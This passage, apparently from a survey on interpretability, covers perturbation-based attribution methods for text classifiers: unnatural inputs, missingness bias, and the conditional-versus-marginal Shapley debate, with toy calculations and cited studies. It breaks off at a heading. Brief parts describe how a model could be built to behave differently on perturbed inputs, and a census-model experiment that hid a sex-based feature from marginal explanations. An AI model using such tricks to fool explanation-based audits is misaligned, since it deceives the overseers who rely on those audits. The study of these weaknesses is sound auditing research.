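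Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared eight large language models with older fine-tuned models. The tasks included MNLI and ANLI, which use sentence pairs in the same way as e-SNLI. They removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, and calculated how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c},$$

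where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Fine-tuned RoBERTa retained 72% on MNLI without nouns, which means that its accuracy fell from 87.8% to about 73%. The seven large language models that answered without reasoning first retained between 36% and 70%, so they were no more tolerant than the older model. Size made little difference: the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 retained 68% and 70%.

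The choice of dataset mattered more. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same seven models retained only 14% to 29% of their performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap to superficial cues in MNLI, such as negation in the second sentence, that survive the removal of nouns. To rule out memorisation, they tested eight models on 368 new sentence pairs. All eight retained more performance on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs without its cues. Models may therefore score well on broken text only because the removal left such cues in place.

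Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had more similar results on the two tasks than the other models did, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on such cues, but this evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that removing words pushed many models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer on 65% of MNLI items, up from 38%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose from 52% to 87%. To correct for this, they subtracted each answer's average score over all the altered items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. The correction reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the loss came from a general preference for one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained performance rose from 22% to 49%. LIME and SHAP use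 the model's raw outputs, so they don't correct for this preference.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how a model handles any particular altered text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, can shift a lot even when its output changes little. Garg and Beck trained a simple linear classifier on hidden states from the first block of each model's layers to predict which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer. Given one prompt that failed and one that succeeded, the classifier rated the failed prompt as riskier 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

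## What do unnatural inputs do to the attribution scores?

Attribution scores depend mostly on a model's outputs for altered texts, which training does little to determine when those texts are unnatural.

### One set of predictions, many explanations

We can calculate the effect exactly in the small two-text language from earlier, where "San Francisco" and "New York" are equally common. Suppose a classifier that detects Californian cities gives 1 to "San Francisco" and 0 to "New York". It also gives $a$ to "San York" and $b$ to "New Francisco", the two combinations that never occur.

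The Shapley values for "San Francisco" require the value of every subset of its words. The marginal value function fills each gap without regard to the kept word, and it draws a whole phrase if both words are missing:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.5, \quad v(\{\text{San}\}) = 0.5 + 0.5a, \quad v(\{\text{Francisco}\}) = 0.5 + 0.5b, \quad v(\{\text{San, Francisco}\}) = 1.$$

We then average the effect of adding "San" first and adding it second:

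$$\phi_{\text{San}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5b) = 0.25 + 0.25(a - b).$$

The same calculation for the other word gives $\phi_{\text{Francisco}} = 0.25 - 0.25(a - b)$. These are the scores for four possible classifiers:

| Rule the classifier follows | $a$ | $b$ | Score of "San" | Score of "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first word must be "San" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The second word must be "Francisco" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
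| Both words must be present | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four classifiers agree on every text in the language, so no test on real text could tell them apart. But "San" gets all the credit in one explanation and "Francisco" gets it all in another, only because the classifiers differ on phrases that nobody writes. The scores always sum to 0.5, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem. The classifiers in the last two rows follow different rules but get identical explanations.

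Leave-one-out has the same weakness. It gives "San" a score of $0.5(1-b)$ and "Francisco" a score of $0.5(1-a)$, so if either word alone is enough, both scores are zero.

A mask token leaves even more undetermined. If the classifier's output is $p$ for "San" plus a mask token, $q$ for a mask token plus "Francisco" and $r$ for two mask tokens, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{San}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q - r), \qquad \phi_{\text{Francisco}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p + q - r).$$

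Even the total, $1 - r$, depends on how the classifier responds to a text made up entirely of mask tokens, since only the 1 comes from a real text.

### What determines the outputs on unseen texts

If the training data don't determine $a$ and $b$, the starting weights and training settings do. For example, a logistic regression adds up one weight per word and converts the sum to a probability. "San" and "Francisco" always appear together, so each step of gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount, and any difference between their starting weights remains after training.

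Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 for "San", −0.5 for "Francisco", and zero for "New" and "York". After long training, the classifier's outputs on the real phrases are close to 1 and 0, but $a$ is 0.62 and $b$ is 0.38. This gives "San" a score of 0.31 and "Francisco" a score of 0.19. Swapping the starting weights of "San" and "Francisco" would swap their scores. A penalty on large weights would gradually make the scores equal, so the explanation also depends on a training setting unrelated to the cities.

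Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Suppose we explain its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. The altered text is always a lone mask token, which never appears in the training data, and the attribution score of a word $w$ is $f(w) - f(\text{mask})$. If one training run happens to give the mask token 0.3 and another gives it 0.7, a word that both models rate at 0.5 gets a score of +0.2 from the first and −0.2 from the second.

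Explanations of real classifiers vary between training runs. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained network. They compared explanations only for texts on which both models predicted the same class. For Kernel SHAP, they took the top quarter of tokens from each model and divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either list. The average over four datasets and four types of model was 65%. For a 20-token sentence, that is roughly equivalent to two lists of five tokens sharing four.

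But removing words can't be the whole reason for this disagreement, because the simplest gradient method, which removes nothing, had an average overlap of 68%. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy could also contribute. If a film review contains several positive words, two models can reach the same answer from different words. Some of Kernel SHAP's variation may also be sampling noise.

More recent work also finds several sources of variation. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that a method's preference for particular words or positions can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 200 fine-tuned models per dataset that differ only in their seed. It compares only models of similar accuracy, on texts where they all agree. But it uses layer-wise relevance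 propagation, which traces the output back through the network without removing words, so it can't show how much removal adds to the variation. Running LIME or SHAP on the same models and texts would be a good way to find out.

### High scores for neutral words

Unfamiliar inputs can also make unimportant words look important. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, compared two removal operators on film reviews from SST-2. Zero erasure replaces a word with the padding token, while input marginalization averages the outputs over likely substitutes. They calculated scores from the log odds, where $p$ is the predicted probability on the full text and $p'$ is the probability with the word removed:

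$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.53. Replacing it with "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977, which gives a score of 0.13. "Clearly a great fun" isn't good English either, but its tokens all appeared in the ordinary reviews used to train the classifier.

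SST-2 includes human sentiment ratings for individual words, so Kim and colleagues could check the scores of words that people consider neutral. Across 500 explanations, these words had an average score of 0.175 with zero erasure and 0.053 with input marginalization. Zero erasure also gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". Kim and colleagues suggest that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so removing almost anything looks like removing evidence.

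The drop from 0.175 to 0.053 probably overstates the size of the error. A language model often proposes the original word as its own replacement, which leaves the text unchanged and pulls every word's score towards zero, even if the word is important. The ratio between the scores of neutral and emotional words would therefore be a better measure than the neutral average alone. The human ratings also don't show which words the classifier uses. For example, the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied relied on "Posting", which any human rater would call neutral.

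### Missingness bias

Masking can also push predictions towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this effect and demonstrated it with images. As they blacked out more random square patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

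A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the model was apparently responding to the mask. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most important parts of the image first. We would expect the opposite if missing information were the main cause. Their explanation is that the important parts usually form one connected area, which looks less like a maze than scattered squares do.

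The bias made LIME's explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues computed LIME scores for the same images with eight different colours in place of the removed regions. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of tokens, they could drop the tokens for the removed regions, which avoided the choice of colour and largely eliminated the bias.

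Most text classifiers are also transformers, so the ResNet results may exaggerate the problem for text. But text models show similar shifts, such as the drift towards a single answer that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found after removing words.

Jain and colleagues measured the bias by how unevenly the predictions were spread over the classes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If $P(k)$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $k$ and $P'(k)$ is the share of masked inputs, then

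$$\text{missingness bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_k P'(k) \ln \frac{P'(k)}{P(k)}.$$

For example, if a classifier labels 50% of intact reviews as positive but only 20% of masked ones, the bias is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19$. The bias is zero if the shares don't change. Sridhar and colleagues also applied the measure to text by having Llama-3.1-8B answer medical exam questions in which a placeholder replaced some of the words.

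The measure captures only the overall share of predictions in each class, so it can be misleading in both directions. If the two classes were equally common and a classifier flipped half its predictions in each, the bias would be zero even though the predictions had become useless. If 60% of reviews are positive and every word is masked, the most accurate strategy is always to answer "positive", but a classifier that did this would have a bias of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$.

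Shapley values show the effect most clearly because they sum to the output on the full text minus the output on the fully masked text. Suppose a classifier should give a fully masked review a 0.5 probability of being positive but gives it 0.2. The scores then sum to 0.75 rather than 0.45 for a review it rates at 0.95, and to −0.15 rather than −0.45 for a review it rates at 0.05. Words in positive reviews therefore seem to matter much more than words in negative ones, even though the classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.95 in both cases.

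If the shift depends only on how many tokens are masked, every token gets an equal share of it. A shift of 0.3 across 20 tokens raises each score by 0.3/20 = 0.015. The ranking stays the same, but a slightly negative score can become positive. If masking some words causes a larger shift than masking others, the ranking can change too.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, derived a related result for scores that measure how much a set of features improves a model's predictions over a whole dataset. They define the predictive power of a set $S$ as the average reduction in the model's loss when it receives the features in $S$ instead of a fully perturbed input. For the usual classification loss, this splits into three parts:

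$$\text{power}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term compares the true class frequencies $P_Y$ with the output $f_\varnothing$ on a fully perturbed input. The middle term is the information that the outputs on $S$ carry about the correct label $Y$. The last term is the calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Suppose the two classes are equally common, but the model gives a fully masked text a 0.9 probability of being positive. The first term is then 0.51. If the model always outputs 0.5 when given only the words in $S$, the other two terms are zero, so a set of words with no information about the label still gets a predictive power of 0.51.

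Decker and colleagues tested their approach on images and tables, but the formula applies equally to text. Their bound on the error in individual explanations is less useful, because at 95% confidence it is always at least 4.9, while the mean squared error of Shapley values for a probability can't exceed 4 anyway.

### Confident predictions on fragments

Models aren't always less confident on damaged text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. This usually left one or two words that made no sense on their own, rather than the important words we might expect.

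In one example, a model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When the question was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In another, a model predicted that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicted a sentence about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. When the first sentence was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, even though the couple were dancing.

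People did much worse on the shortened texts. On the reading-comprehension task, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. For sentence pairs where one sentence implied the other, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. But they were still right on 60.6% of contradictions, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so some of these fragments may have kept useful information. The models also still received the full paragraph, image or other sentence, and could have learned to predict the answer from that alone.

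Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training, which rewards confident predictions on real examples but does not train models to give low-confidence predictions on nonsensical inputs. The models they tested predate BERT, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

These outputs can distort scores in the opposite direction from zero erasure. If a model stays confident after losing an essential word, leave-one-out gives that word a score near zero. Shapley values also include comparisons between near-empty texts. For the eight-token Tesla question, the comparison between "did" alone and an empty question carries one-eighth of the weight in the score of "did". That comparison uses the model's 0.91 confidence on "did" alone.

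Removing words can also change the scores abruptly. In a question about which company won free advertisement, Feng and colleagues removed the least important word at each step and recalculated the leave-one-out scores. After a single removal, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important, so no single number can describe its contribution.

### Is the score wrong if the removal really changed the output?

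The explanation method may not be to blame for any of this. Feng and colleagues discuss the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", which is asked about a paragraph that gives practice venues for both the Broncos and the Panthers. Removing "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable but barely changes the model's confidence, so leave-one-out gives the word a score near zero. Feng and colleagues consider this a failure of the model, which ignored a word it needed, and the low score correctly reflects how little the model relied on that word.

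Hase and colleagues state the general form of this objection themselves. When a trained model's output changes, the change in input must be the cause, because nothing else changed. The output might have been different if the model had seen such texts in training, but then it would have been a different model. By this reasoning, the scores in the toy language are correct too, because a classifier with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ does decide by the first word alone.

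Hase and colleagues reply that the scores may be accurate but don't mean what people take them to mean. They suggest that most people expect an explanation to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence. A score that depends heavily on the random seed or on the model's built-in tendencies reflects something else. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

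The reply works if the explanation is meant to show how a classifier will handle garbled or incomplete text, since that requires exactly these outputs. But the outputs will mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier learned about "San" from the data, because the data contained nothing that could separate "San" from "Francisco". People usually describe these methods in a way closer to the second use, but Hase and colleagues assume this expectation rather than measuring it. The seed also affects predictions on ordinary text, so some of the variation between explanations reflects real differences in what the models learned.

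Hase and colleagues also compared standard models with models trained on masked copies of their inputs. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, they used random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points in the standard models and 31.6 in the models trained on masked inputs. This suggests that much of the removed words' apparent importance comes from the models' unfamiliarity with missing words, though it isn't conclusive, because training on masked text may also have taught the models to rely on more of the passage.

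The objection is weakest when we can't trust the model's builder, because a model can be designed to behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones. Its scores would then accurately describe how it treats perturbed texts but reveal little about how it treats real ones.

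## Should missing words be filled in with or without regard to context?

Filling each gap with words that fit the rest of the text would avoid most unnatural inputs. But researchers disagree about whether explanations should do this, because it can credit words that have no effect on the model. Most of the debate concerns tabular data rather than text. It goes back to the conditional and marginal value functions, which Lundberg and Lee treated as approximately equal.

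### The two definitions

Let $u$ be one possible filling of the removed positions $\bar S$, and let $p$ be its probability in the language. The conditional value function weights each filling by its probability given the kept words, while the marginal value function weights it by its overall probability:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \sum_u p(u \mid x_S)\, f(x_S, u), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \sum_u p(u)\, f(x_S, u).$$

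The marginal version ignores only the dependence between removed words and kept words. It still samples the removed words jointly, so they fit each other.

The two functions agree when every word is missing and when none is, so their Shapley values add up to the same total, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The dispute is about how to divide that total among the words.

Many papers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold" and the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", where the manifold is the region of realistic inputs.

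### The toy language again

In the language that contains only "San Francisco" and "New York", the marginal scores depend on $a$ and $b$, the classifier's outputs on the impossible phrases "San York" and "New Francisco". The conditional scores do not. "San" is always followed by "Francisco", and "Francisco" always follows "San", so keeping either word restores the whole phrase:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0.5, \qquad v(\{\text{San}\}) = v(\{\text{Francisco}\}) = v(\{\text{San, Francisco}\}) = 1.$$

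Whichever word comes first raises the value by 0.5, and the second word adds nothing. Each word therefore gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.25$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

| Rule the classifier follows | Marginal scores ("San", "Francisco") | Conditional scores ("San", "Francisco") |
|---|---|---|
| The first word must be "San" | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| The second word must be "Francisco" | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
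| Both words must be present | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Either word is enough | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If the classifier uses only the first word, the conditional version still gives "Francisco" half the credit. The marginal version correctly gives it none, but to do so it must run the classifier on phrases that don't occur in real text.

No method can avoid both problems. The four classifiers give the same outputs on every real text, so a method that runs them only on real texts must give them all the same scores. But a method that gives zero to unused words must score the first two classifiers differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that computes the marginal version using only realistic fillings. In the toy language, those fillings produce only the two real phrases, so the compromise would also give the classifiers the same scores.

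With conditional filling, leave-one-out gives "San" in "San Francisco" a score of zero. When "San" is removed, the filling step predicts it from "Francisco" and puts it back, so the classifier's output doesn't change. "Francisco" gets a zero for the same reason. Any word that the rest of the text fully determines will get a zero, even if it is the only word the classifier uses.

### The case for ignoring context

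Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their case for the marginal version on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that a text contains "San", we also expect "Francisco", so any change in the expected output could be due to either word. If we set the first word to "San" by hand and leave the other word to chance, any change must be due to "San". In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causality, setting the inputs in $S$ gives

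$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of an object from the values entered into a program. Only the entered values cause the output, and anyone can enter any combination of them. This answers the objection that nobody can change one word of a city's name in the real world and leave the other to chance. "San York" is a legitimate input for testing a text model even though it isn't a place. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity for the wrong reason, and attempts to bring SHAP closer to the conditional version make it worse.

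Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) because it violates a requirement they call Dummy, under which a feature that never affects the model's output must get a score of zero. Shapley's original axioms include a similar rule, but it applies to the value function $v$ rather than to the model $f$. In the toy language, $v$ depends on "Francisco" even if $f$ does not, because knowing the second word reveals the first.

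Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, using records of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that this could mislead a fairness review, since a feature that the developers had deliberately excluded could appear to influence the model.

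The conditional version can also break down when we estimate it directly from data. Suppose a patient shares no exact value, such as age or blood pressure, with anyone else in the records. Any one value then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

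Sundararajan and Najmi instead recommend Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with their values in one fixed reference input. For text, one version of this replaces missing words with a mask token. It satisfies Dummy, but its results depend on how the model handles mask tokens.

### The case for using context

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want the value of a subset of features, $v(S)$, to be close to the model's output on the full input when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation of the output given those features is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If we know that a text starts with "San", it makes no sense to guess the classifier's output from "San York".

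Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the marginal version is easy to manipulate. A developer who replaced the first rule in the table above with the second would move all the marginal credit from "San" to "Francisco" without changing the conditional scores or any prediction on real text.

Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. But the marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks remained similar.

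The zero accurately describes the computation, because the new network barely responds to the recorded sex. But it is misleading as evidence of fairness, because the network treats nearly everyone as before, presumably because other features carry the same information. The conditional score shows that the predictions are still associated with sex, but it would also be non-zero for a network that had never used sex and relied on a legitimate feature correlated with it. Sundararajan and Najmi can therefore cite fairness as an argument against the conditional version, while Frye and colleagues cite it as an argument in favour.

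Frye and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the right features in artificial data. Each normal data point had 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. A detector built from random decision trees identified every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. The marginal explanations were wrong in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

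The marginal version failed because it mixed features from points with different hidden values, which turned normal points into outliers that the detector then flagged. The same could happen with a text classifier that detects spam or machine-written text by looking for unusual combinations of words, because marginal filling would produce such combinations in every text.

### Tests that assume their own answer

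The outlier test is more informative than most experiments in this debate because the correct answer is known from how the data were made. But that answer explains why a point is unusual, and the detector could have identified the point in some other way.

Other experiments use one side's definition of a correct score. Aas and colleagues simulated three correlated features and compared several methods with the conditional Shapley values, which they treated as the true ones. The original Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. This shows that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional scores poorly when features are correlated, but it doesn't test whether conditional scores are the right ones to use.

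Janzing and colleagues did the reverse. They tested both versions on linear models, including models of smartphone sensor data, and defined the correct score of feature $j$ as $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. The marginal version came closer to this score. But for a linear model, that formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version could differ from it only through estimation error.

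### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. The marginal version is true to the model because it credits only the features the model uses. The conditional version is true to the data because it divides credit among features that carry the same information.

One of their examples makes the difference easy to calculate. The model is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, every feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and we want to explain the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations are. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$ and follow a normal distribution, knowing that one of them is 1 makes the expected value of the other $\rho$. The conditional scores are then

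$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 1, the second and third features both get 2.5, although one has a larger coefficient than the other.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This supports the marginal version for people who want to know what would change a decision. But the result was largely guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in their logistic regression is the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. Real applicants also can't change one feature at a time if, for example, a higher income would change how much they borrow.

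Their other example is about finding the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes the model didn't use.

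Chen and colleagues got a similar result faster by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. With that model, the marginal scores also found more of the 40. Training it took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours. Someone interested in the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both versions as general measures of importance, arguing that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match their proposed uses. They make an exception only for narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. A related paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that for some functions with yes/no inputs, features that appear in no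 minimal rule explaining the output can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones.

In the toy language, no single score can both credit only the words a model uses and ignore the model's outputs on impossible texts, which supports part of this criticism. Chen and colleagues consider the criticism too strong, and their reply is convincing for people who already know which question they want to answer. It is less useful to someone who runs a SHAP library with default settings and reads the result as "importance".

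The question remains open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the marginal version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring how well features predict the outcome, much as Chen and colleagues do. It adds that the marginal version implicitly assumes we can change features independently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. It also cites Aas and colleagues under the marginal version, although their paper argues for the conditional one, so checking a paper's formula is safer than relying on the label.

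### What changes when the features are words

The definitions apply unchanged to text, but both versions are harder to compute. In a table, a missing income can be filled in from another person's record because a column always means the same thing. The seventh word of a text has no fixed meaning, so taking the missing words from the same positions in another review would mostly produce nonsense, and the other review might be too short. This is probably why text explanations usually use placeholders or deletion rather than true marginal filling. The practical choice for text is therefore between a fixed placeholder and a context-dependent replacement.

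The Dummy requirement also matters less for text. A linear model can ignore a column completely, but a transformer processes every token, and almost any token has at least a tiny effect on the output. The objection to the conditional version is then that it can give a lot of credit to a word that has very little effect, rather than one with no effect.

The main difficulty with the conditional version is estimating it. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists having to model the conditional distributions as a disadvantage even for tabular data. One method from Aas and colleagues gives more weight to training examples whose values are close to those of the kept features, but it worked well only when they conditioned on a few features at a time. A text may have dozens of kept words, and a search for other texts with the same words in the same positions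 would soon find only the original, which is the problem Sundararajan and Najmi described.

A language model can estimate which words are likely even if the exact context has never occurred before. Input marginalization uses one in this way, so it is an estimate of the conditional version. But a language model's mistakes bring back the influence of impossible texts. Suppose it fills the gap after "San" with "York" with probability $q$, and fills the gap before "Francisco" with "New" equally often. The scores are then

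$$\phi_{\text{San}} = 0.25 + \tfrac{q}{2}(a - b), \qquad \phi_{\text{Francisco}} = 0.25 - \tfrac{q}{2}(a - b).$$

These are the conditional scores at $q = 0$ and the marginal scores at $q = 0.5$. For a classifier that uses only the first word, a 2% error rate gives scores of 0.26 for the first word and 0.24 for the second, while a 20% error rate gives 0.35 and 0.15. A weak language model therefore produces a mixture of conditional and marginal scores, and in real text we wouldn't know the proportions.

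Frye and colleagues avoid generating replacements by training a second network on partly masked inputs to predict the original model's output on the full inputs. The predictions that minimize squared error are the conditional values, so a well-trained second network estimates them directly. In the toy language, it would learn to output 1 for "San" followed by a mask. In their experiments with tables and images of digits, this method was more accurate than generating replacements and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. The explanation then depends on how well the second network has learned to predict the original model's output.

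Filling in missing words also requires choosing which language the probabilities should describe. For a film-review classifier, likely replacements could come from film reviews, general English or the texts its users submit. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* that this kind of choice can matter even for the marginal version. They trained one network on correlated features and another on uncorrelated ones, and the SHAP values differed. The difference almost disappeared when they drew replacements for both networks from the uncorrelated data, so it had come from the replacements rather than the networks.

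*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version in which setting one feature also changes the features it causes. In text, too, it can be ambiguous which features cause which. If a writer first chooses a city and then writes its name, the choice of city causes both words and neither word causes the other, so the scores are the same as in the marginal version. If each word causes the next, as when a language model writes from left to right, setting "San" also produces "Francisco", but setting "Francisco" still leaves the first word to be drawn at random. The scores are then $0.5 - 0.25b$ for "San" and $0.25b$ for "Francisco", which still depend on $b$, the model's output for an impossible phrase.

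### Letting a language model supply its own probabilities

When the model to be explained is itself a language model, it can provide the conditional distribution. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token in a prompt by how much it raises the probability of the model's response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $r$, the score of token $i$ is

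$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid x_{\text{others}})\, P(r \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ in position } i)},$$

where $w$ runs over the model's whole vocabulary. The denominator is the response's average probability over all substitutes, weighted by how likely the model finds each of them given the other prompt tokens. Language models give probabilities only for the next token, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take the later part of the prompt into account. The score is a form of leave-one-out with conditional filling.

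Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. This matches the toy language, where leave-one-out with conditional filling gives both "San" and "Francisco" a score of zero. A score near zero can therefore mean that a token doesn't matter or that the other tokens already imply it. Shilpika and colleagues also measured how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible substitutes, which helps to separate the two cases. A score near zero with a wide spread suggests that the token is unimportant.

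Using a model's own probabilities to fill in missing words is risky, because conditional filling avoids unnatural text only if the model gives such text a low probability. For example, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters split "Passage" into two tokens and gave "entence" a higher probability than the original second token, which would make "Passentence". This is probably because the word "Sentence" is common in prompts of this kind. "Passentence" is no more natural than "San York", although the substitution led to a more coherent answer and is useful information about the model.

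### Who needs which answer

A developer looking for faults usually needs to know which words the model uses, so the marginal version or a placeholder is the better choice. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", which is part of the header NNTP-Posting-Host. If that word were removed, a language model would almost certainly restore it from the rest of the header, so leave-one-out with conditional filling would give it a score near zero and hide the fault. Conditional Shapley values would spread the credit over the whole header, which would still reveal that something was wrong.

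Researchers who want to learn about language or its writers have the same problem as those looking for cancer genes. For example, if they train a classifier to find the words that distinguish two groups of patients, they don't want to miss a word because the classifier happened to rely on a synonym. The conditional version suits them better, although a simpler model that spreads its weights across synonyms may work as well.

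Auditors have reason to look at both marginal and conditional scores. If a model screens job applications, a low marginal score for "she" doesn't rule out discrimination, because the model could infer the applicant's sex from other words. A high conditional score doesn't prove that the model uses sex, because "she" may be associated with something else the model uses. If the two scores differ widely, the auditor should look for the other words that carry the information.

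People affected by a decision often want to know what they could have written instead. Neither way of filling in missing words quite shows them this, because both average over replacements the person may never have considered. If they can submit texts to the model, testing the rewrite they have in mind is more reliable than any score.

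## Does replacing words with a language model's suggestions help?

A language model can replace removed words with ones that suit the context. This makes the altered texts more natural, but it hasn't reliably improved the explanations. In the most careful comparison so far, the substitutes helped LIME slightly and didn't help leave-one-out.

### The algorithm

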